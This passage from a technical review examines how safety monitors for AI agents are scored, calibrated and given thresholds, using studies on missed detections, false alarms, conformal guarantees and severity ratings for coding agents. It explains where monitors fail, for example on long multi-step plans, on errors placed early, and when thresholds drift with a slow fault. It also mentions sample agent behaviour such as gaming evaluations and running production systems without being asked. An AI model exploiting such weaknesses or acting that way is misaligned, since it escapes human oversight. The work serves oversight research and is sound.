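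Han and colleagues also asked the monitors for an error probability from 0 to 100 and calculated the AUC, to test whether the monitors had only become more suspicious of everything, which a stricter threshold could fix. On the shopping tasks, the AUC fell for every monitor as the reviews went from two actions to eight, so no new threshold could restore the lost performance. On the app tasks, the AUC fell detectably only for the smallest monitor, but resetting the thresholds on held-out data still closed only 5 to 50% of the gap to single-action reviews.

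The main cause was missing information. If a plan looks up an order and then refunds it, a monitor that reviews both steps in advance can't see what the lookup returned. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier steps, which a real monitor wouldn't have, Llama's false alarm rate with eight shopping actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the difference rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Adding meaningless text of similar length had no such effect. On the app tasks, the missing results explained only 38% of the rise in false alarms.

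Placing the error last also inflated the results for long reviews. A smaller monitor, with 14 billion parameters, caught every error in the last of eight actions but only 24% of those in the fourth.

### Misses and false alarms across 22 models

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used matched pairs to test judgements of single items. Their benchmark contains 3,010 samples, one bad and one good for each task. The bad samples include insecure code, answers that give in to a misleading hint, and attempts to game an evaluation. They asked 22 language models for a yes-or-no verdict on each sample and measured the miss rate (one minus the detection rate) and the false alarm rate.

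Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54). We'd expect this if the models differed partly in how readily they flag violations. Asking the monitor in the prompt to quote evidence also reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, and including worked examples often did the same.

Each bad sample is matched with one good sample, so the earlier formula for pass/fail verdicts converts these two rates into matched-pair accuracy. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on two kinds of coding sample, before and after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on their full training set, which had no examples of models gaming an evaluation.

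| Samples | Training | Missed | False alarms | Matched-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Before | 59% | 29% | 56% |
| Insecure code | After | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Gaming an evaluation | Before | 49% | 35% | 58% |
| Gaming an evaluation | After | 70% | 7% | 62% |

On insecure code, the fine-tuned model became far better at telling bad samples from good ones. Yang and colleagues describe the gaming result as a failure to generalise, because the miss rate rose from 49% to 70%. But false alarms fell by even more, so the model became slightly better at separating bad samples from good ones and much less likely to flag either. The benchmark records only verdicts, so it is unknown whether a different threshold would bring the misses back down. An earlier version of the paper lists the lack of calibrated confidence scores as a limitation.

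Training on a single category produced clearer failures. A version trained only on answers that followed misleading hints missed at most 21% of bad samples in any category but flagged 64 to 93% of the good ones.

### When half the alarms are false

Reviewers see only flagged items, so the figure most visible to them is the share of alarms that are false. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from three published safety monitors for agents, in four combinations of monitor and dataset. They found that 239 of the 510 alarms were false, with the share ranging from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four combinations.

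This share is one minus precision, so unlike a false alarm rate, it depends on the base rate of harmful runs. If half the runs in these datasets were harmful, the monitors' detection rate would be only 1.13 times their false alarm rate (271 correct alarms divided by 239 false ones). At that ratio, in a stream where 0.1% of runs are harmful, about one alarm in 880 would be correct.

A stricter threshold would do little to help, because false alarms mostly didn't have lower suspicion scores than correct ones. Within the flagged runs, the monitors' scores separated false alarms from correct ones with an average AUC of 0.55. Of the 27 alarms with the lowest suspicion scores, 12 were false, about as many as in a random selection.

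Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to find the false alarms. For each combination, they trained it on 40 unflagged runs that people had confirmed as safe, and on unlabelled alarms. Of the 27 alarms it ranked as most likely to be false, about 23 were. This lets reviewers clear many false alarms quickly, but they still have to read each alarm, because the other four or so were real. Over all the alarms, the new ranking's AUC was only 0.62.

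### What g-mean squared captures

Some researchers combine detection and false alarms in a single number. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study of how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions, use

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A measure for comparing models that misbehave at different rates should not depend on how often they misbehave. F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection, changes with that rate even if the monitor's performance on good items and on bad items stays the same, while g-mean² does not. G-mean² is also 0 for a monitor that flags everything and 0.25 for one that flags half of all items at random. In the tests by Han and colleagues, Llama's g-mean² falls from 0.64 with two shopping actions to 0.06 with eight, a problem that the detection rate alone doesn't show.

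G-mean² is much less informative about monitors with low false alarm rates. When that rate is near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so g-mean² is almost the same as the detection rate. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the number easy to interpret. But for a team with few reviewers, a false alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1% can make a monitor unusable.

The next table uses the earlier example of 100,000 runs, 100 of them harmful. As before, a review costs $50 and prevents $5,000 of harm if the run is harmful. The last column is the harm prevented minus the cost of all reviews.

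| Detection rate | False alarm rate | g-mean² | False alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.810 | 9,990 | −$54,000 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.792 | 999 | $346,000 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.799 | 100 | $391,000 |

The monitor with the highest g-mean² is the only one that loses money. The simple difference between the two rates hardly separates the monitors either, at 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80. Han and colleagues describe a weighted version that does:

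detection rate − *w* × false alarm rate

where *w* is the number of good runs per harmful one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Here a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $4,950 (the harm minus the review that would have prevented it), so *w* is 999 × 50/4,950, or about 10. The three monitors then score −0.11, 0.70 and 0.79, in line with their savings. With *w* = 1, the measure is the plain difference, which suits this stream only if a miss costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

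Guan and colleagues left setting their monitors' thresholds for a particular false alarm rate on ordinary traffic to future work. They expect false alarms to be rarer there than in their tests, and report informally that similar monitors haven't raised too many on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. In one group of tests, which check whether a monitor can find a known method in a model's solution to a mathematics or physics problem, they couldn't define good items. They set the second factor of g-mean² to 1, which reduces the score to the detection rate, so a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score. To guard against this, they separately tested the monitor on hand-written solutions where the correct answer was no.

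## How can a ranking be turned into a threshold or a probability that holds?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, Fox and colleagues, and Gao carried thresholds over to new data, where the thresholds shifted because the new items differed from those used to set them. A ranking gives only an order, so a team that wants a threshold or a probability also needs labelled items from the stream it will monitor. With those labels, it can get a threshold with a known error limit or a calibrated probability, but only if the ranking of the whole pool is already good.

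### What a good ranking guarantees

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, proved that a good ranking can be converted into a good classifier. Their ranking error is 1 − AUC. Ranking regret is the difference between this error and the lowest error that any score could achieve. Classification regret is defined in the same way for the average cost of decisions, where a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. If π is the base rate and the team uses the best threshold for its score, then

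classification regret ≤ √(2π(1 − π) × ranking regret)

As the ranking approaches the best possible one, the decisions approach the best possible decisions. Similarly, if the team maps scores to probabilities with the best non-decreasing function, the squared error of those probabilities exceeds its minimum by at most √(8π(1 − π) × ranking regret).

The team has to estimate the threshold or the map from labelled examples, which adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution that defines the ranking error. Narasimhan and Agarwal call these guarantees weak because the conversion needs such data. If the score is already a good probability, the team needs no labelled examples, because the best threshold is *c*.

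The bounds are too loose to predict how a monitor for rare harm will perform. With a base rate of 2%, a ranking regret of 0.05 and equal costs, the first bound is 0.044, but a monitor that never flags anything has an average cost of only 0.01. The theorem establishes that the conversion works in the limit.

Narasimhan and Agarwal also tested the conversion on spam emails and internet advertisements. They trained a ranking model on a third of the data, used part of another third to set a threshold, and tested the result on the rest. Setting a threshold on the old ranking worked better than training a new classifier from scratch when there were few new labels. The new classifier did as well or better when there were many, because errors in the old ranking limited how accurate any threshold on it could be.

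High accuracy on matched pairs doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem concerns random pairs from the whole pool, and matched pairs are a tiny and unusual share of those. In the earlier example of five code changes, matched-pair accuracy was perfect, but the missing length check scored below two good pieces of password code. Any map that never decreases must give the missing check a probability no higher than theirs, however many labels the team collects. The team also can't use the matched pairs as the labelled sample, because they aren't random draws from the stream.

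### From scores to probabilities

Suppose a team labels 1,000 randomly chosen code changes and finds 50 bad ones. Its monitor gives each change one of only five scores. The last two columns show the probabilities from the two most common calibration methods.

| Score | Changes | Bad | Share bad | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 30 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
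| 50 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 70 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 90 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 44.1% | 60% |

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the labels:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × score))

Logistic regression chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most likely, here −5.41 and 0.0575. For a score of 70, *a* + *b* × score is −1.39, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 20%.

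Isotonic regression takes the share of bad changes at each score and, working up from the lowest score, merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher score has a lower share. The share falls from 4% at a score of 30 to 3% at 50, so both groups get their combined share of 3.6% (18 out of 500). The other shares already rise with the score, so they stay the same.

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs few labels, but its curve may have the wrong shape. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that the curve follows from assuming that good and bad items both have normally distributed scores with the same variance. In the table, Platt scaling gives the riskiest changes a 44% probability of being bad, when 60% of them were. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but it also fits chance variation. Its 60% estimate for the riskiest changes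 comes from 20 changes, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

*Probability calibration*, a guide to the software library scikit-learn, recommends isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 examples. It also warns that Platt scaling can do badly when one class is rare. Both warnings apply to monitors, since even 1,000 labelled items may include only a few bad ones. Either method needs labelled items that the monitor didn't see in training, or the probabilities will be too extreme.

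A reliability diagram shows how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. It groups items by predicted probability and plots each group's average prediction against the share that turned out to be bad. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a chance of 40 to 49%, so that point lies slightly above the diagonal. If our team read its raw scores as percentages, its points would lie far below the diagonal, since only 20% of the changes that scored 70 were bad.

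Expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of items in each group:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of items in the group) × |average prediction − share bad|

The Brier score, which needs no grouping, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a good one. With a prediction of 20%, a bad change contributes 0.64 and a good one contributes 0.04. Lower is better for both measures.

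| Prediction | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score divided by 100 | 0.254 | 0.128 | 0.797 |
| Platt scaling | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.797 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.039 | 0.804 |
| 5% for every change | 0 | 0.048 | 0.500 |

Isotonic regression gets a perfect calibration error only because it is tested on the same labels it was fitted to. The last row also gets a perfect calibration error, even though it gives every change the same probability. Its Brier score is worse than the two calibrated monitors' scores because the Brier score also rewards separating good items from bad ones. For the same reason, as scikit-learn's guide points out, a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

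Expected calibration error can also hide mistakes among the highest-scoring changes, which a team would review first. Platt scaling is off by 16 percentage points for changes that score 90, but these are only 2% of all changes, so the mistake adds 0.003 to the total. A team should therefore check calibration separately among its highest scores.

Neither method can move an item above one that originally scored higher. Platt scaling with a positive *b* preserves the order exactly, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties. The AUC rises slightly in the table because isotonic regression tied two groups that were in the wrong order. Correcting the order takes extra information. With enough labels for each topic, the team could fit separate maps for password code and message copying, which would remove the 50-point offset between the two topics.

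### When the base rate changes

A probability fitted on one mix of items is wrong for another, but the correction is simple if only the mix has changed. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, so 90% is odds of 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of bad to good items) / (old ratio)

Suppose a team calibrates its monitor on a test set where half the changes are bad, then uses it on a stream where 2% are. The ratio of bad to good changes falls from 1 to 2/98. A score that meant a 90% probability of being bad on the test set, or odds of 9, now means odds of 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 15.5%.

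The team can also move the threshold instead of adjusting the scores. For equal costs, Silva Filho and colleagues give a new threshold of *r*/(*r* + *r*′) when the ratio changes from *r* to *r*′, which here raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.98. With the costs used earlier, where a review is worthwhile if the true risk exceeds 1%, the threshold on the test set's scale would be 0.33.

The correction assumes that bad items and good items each keep the same distribution of scores as before. That is reasonable if flaws become rarer but remain the same kinds of flaw. It fails if the test set contains crude planted flaws and the stream contains subtle ones.

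The team also has to know the new base rate. If the true rate were 1% instead of 2%, the change in the example would have a risk of 8.3%, about half the corrected figure. The team can't estimate the base rate from flagged items alone, so it has to review a random sample of the stream. If it finds 20 bad items among 1,000, the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

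Even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't directly limit the false alarm rate, because they give the chance that a run succeeded, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an agent that rarely succeeds. A monitor gives 99% of the agent's runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. Flagging every run with a chance of 1% or less produces a false alarm rate of about 50%, not 1%, because about half of all successful runs are in the larger, low-scoring group.

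To control the false alarm rate, a team needs scores from known good items. A threshold that flags 5% of those items can still have a true false alarm rate above 5%, because the sample may be unrepresentative. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them.

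Their solution is to put the threshold at one of the highest scores among *m* independent good items. Take the strictest case, where the monitor flags only items that outscore all *m* of them. The true false alarm rate exceeds α only if every one of the *m* scores falls outside the top α of the distribution of good items. For continuous scores, this has a probability of (1 − α)^*m*. To keep it to at most δ, the team needs

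*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the team needs 59 good items. For a limit of 1% at the same confidence, log 0.05 / log 0.99 is 298.1, so the team needs 299. With fewer items, this method gives no usable threshold, which is why Gao's procedure never set one for the browser agent, which had 23 independent good examples.

The minimum sample gives a very strict threshold. A new good item outscores all 59 others only one time in 60, so the false alarm rate averages 1.7% instead of the permitted 5%. The stricter threshold usually lowers detection too. With 93 good items, the team can use the second-highest score as the threshold. With 1,000, it can use about the 39th-highest, and the false alarm rate averages 3.9%.

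The formula requires independent items, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten items. It also assumes future good items come from the same distribution, and it guarantees nothing about detection. Gao therefore treats three problems separately: having enough good items to set a threshold, having a score that detects anything at that threshold, and having new data that resemble the old. Only the first reliably gets easier with more labels.

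### Controlling false alarms on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs fewer examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score a model's output after every step and raise an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold. The paper counts false alarms over whole outputs, so the limit on false alarms covers the repeated checks.

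If a threshold flags *k* of *n* known good outputs, their rule accepts it only when

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target false alarm rate

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next output as if it were also a false alarm, which makes up for the limited sample. With 199 good outputs and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. Even if it flags none, 1/(*n* + 1) must be within the target, which sets the minimum sample size.

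| Target false alarm rate | Good items needed, control on average | Good items needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

"On average" means over all the samples a team might have drawn. A team has only one sample, and if it contains 19 good outputs, there is a 38% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a version with a high-confidence guarantee, which detects somewhat less. Even the average guarantee can require more data than a team has. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had 50 engines for calibration, but a 1% target required 99, so it never acted at that target.

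Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on solutions to mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful conversations, with false alarm limits as low as 5%. Both versions stayed within the limits. Detection depended mostly on the score used. Detection was close to 100% on the conversation dataset whose training split was used to tune the scoring model, but stayed below 80% on the other, where the score came from a general safety classifier. On mathematics, replacing a dedicated scoring model with the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions cut detection from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

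Sadhuka and colleagues detect more failed runs from the same scores by using the scores' history. At each step, they estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and set a high-confidence threshold on that ratio. On a set of multi-step questions, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, this detected 78% of failed runs with 31% false alarms. A high-confidence threshold on the raw scores detected only 36%, with 12% false alarms. Recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression and using the limit as the cutoff did not reliably keep false alarms within it. Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the history-based method. In mathematics, it often detected more errors, but later in the solution. On one of the two sets of conversations, the simple threshold did better.

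All these guarantees assume that the calibration data and the deployment data are alike. Conformal risk control requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. A new model, a new type of customer or an attacker who studies the monitor can break this assumption. These experiments drew calibration and test items from the same datasets, so they show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not how badly it fails when it doesn't.

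A monitor can instead keep adjusting its threshold so that the share of flagged items stays fixed. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that a threshold that adapts to harmless drift also adapts to a slow, real fault. If an agent's behaviour gradually worsens and all its scores rise, the threshold rises with them, so the alarm rate stays on target and the fault goes unnoticed. A team can avoid this by regularly labelling a random sample of new items and resetting the threshold from the ones labelled good.

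### Comparing each item with fixed references

A team whose judge is better at comparing than at scoring can keep the comparisons by comparing every new item with the same set of reference items. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale from comparisons, measuring the distance between two items by how often people prefer one to the other. Schools and exam boards use a similar method, called comparative judgement, to mark essays. Examiners decide which of two essays is better, a statistical model turns many such decisions into marks, and essays with known marks can link a new batch to an old scale.

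For a monitor, suppose five reference code changes have suspicion levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a Bradley–Terry scale. The judge finds a new change more suspicious than the lowest three and less suspicious than the other two. The best estimate of its level is the value θ at which the expected number of wins equals the actual number:

σ(θ + 2) + σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) + σ(θ − 2) = 3

This gives θ = 0.59. Unlike the Elo ratings that Huang and Zhou used, this score doesn't depend on which other items arrive that day, so the team can set a lasting threshold on it.

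The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 1.1, slightly more than the distance between neighbouring references. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. Even with only five references, comparing an item with each one in both orders takes ten calls, or a million calls for 100,000 agent runs. Repeating a comparison adds little if the judge gives nearly the same answer every time, so greater precision requires more references, which people must first place on the scale.

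References also don't remove a judge's bias about topics. If the judge rates all password code as suspicious, it will rank good password code as more suspicious than too many of the references, and that code will get a high score. The team still needs labelled good items to set the threshold, and it has to place the references again whenever it changes the judge.

Long items are also hard to compare in pairs, as Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They had language models judge how successful conversations between strangers were, using recordings at least 25 minutes long. Two conversations often didn't fit into one prompt, and two of the four models picked the first conversation about 90% of the time. One of these, Phi-4-Multimodal, did no better than chance at comparing conversations. Its standalone scores, based on the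 audio, ordered 94% of pairs correctly when one conversation was very successful and the other very unsuccessful, and 66% in a more typical set.

### Moving a score map to new conversations

Züfle and colleagues therefore used reference items in a less demanding way. Each judge scores 32 conversations that humans have already rated, and a linear map then adjusts its scores to match the mean (0.785) and standard deviation (0.094) of the human ratings. If a judge's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, then a score of 0.75 is one standard deviation above its mean and becomes 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88.

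They fitted the maps on the strangers' conversations and tested them on 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights with either a human agent or one of four AI systems. They measured the distance between judges' score distributions as the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. For overall success, the maps reduced this distance from 1.44 to 0.29. A variant that chose the line to minimise the distance on the reference items reduced it to 0.19.

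So the map carried over in the sense that the judges still used similar scales, but that doesn't show their scores were right. A map that gave every call the same score would also reduce the distance to zero. When people compared the calls, they agreed on which agent had handled the task better in 84% of cases. Choosing the shorter call was right 65% of the time, and no judge did better. The map couldn't help, because it doesn't change how a judge ranks the calls. Züfle and colleagues had no human ratings of single calls to check the adjusted scores against, and they didn't test a threshold.

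### Severity scores for coding agents

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares judges' scores for single items with reference labels. The researchers inserted failures, such as exposed passwords, ignored instructions and unwanted deletions, into real sessions with AI coding agents. Sixteen language models then rated the severity of the failure in each of 2,904 sessions on a scale of 1 to 10. "Calibration" here means how close a score is to the reference severity, not whether it gives a correct probability of harm.

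The study measures order with rank correlation and scale with mean absolute error, the average distance from the reference score. The best single judge for ranking, Claude Opus 4.8, reached a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89 without extended reasoning, but its scores were off by almost one point on average.

The constant part of such an error is easy to remove. If a judge rated every session two points too low, adding two points would fix it. Errors that vary from session to session are harder to correct, as two of Apollo's examples show.

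| Session | Reference | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a live production system when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent saves a website token that is public by design | 2 | 3 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, Opus misses the serious failure and GPT-5.5 flags both sessions. Lowering the threshold to 5 makes Opus right about both. No threshold can separate the sessions for GPT-5.5, because it gave them the same score. Two examples can't establish which model is better overall, and across the whole dataset Apollo found the two models about equally close to the reference scores.

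Averaging scores from different models corrected some of these errors. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had a rank correlation of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85, and the best group of three reduced the error to 0.82. Asking one model repeatedly helped much less. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, so the best groups combined models from different companies. Apollo chose these groups on the same data it used to evaluate them, which makes their advantage look somewhat larger than it is.

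The reference scores come from language models too, although those models knew which failure the researchers had inserted. Apollo refined the process until the scores matched the researchers' judgement in 99 of 100 sessions, but the scores could still share biases with the judges. The study leaves the choice of threshold to the user and reports no detection or false alarm rates. One threshold may not suit every kind of failure, since a single judge's mean absolute error differed by up to 0.9 points between kinds. A team that wants the same false alarm rate for deletions as for ignored instructions would need enough good sessions of each kind to set two thresholds.
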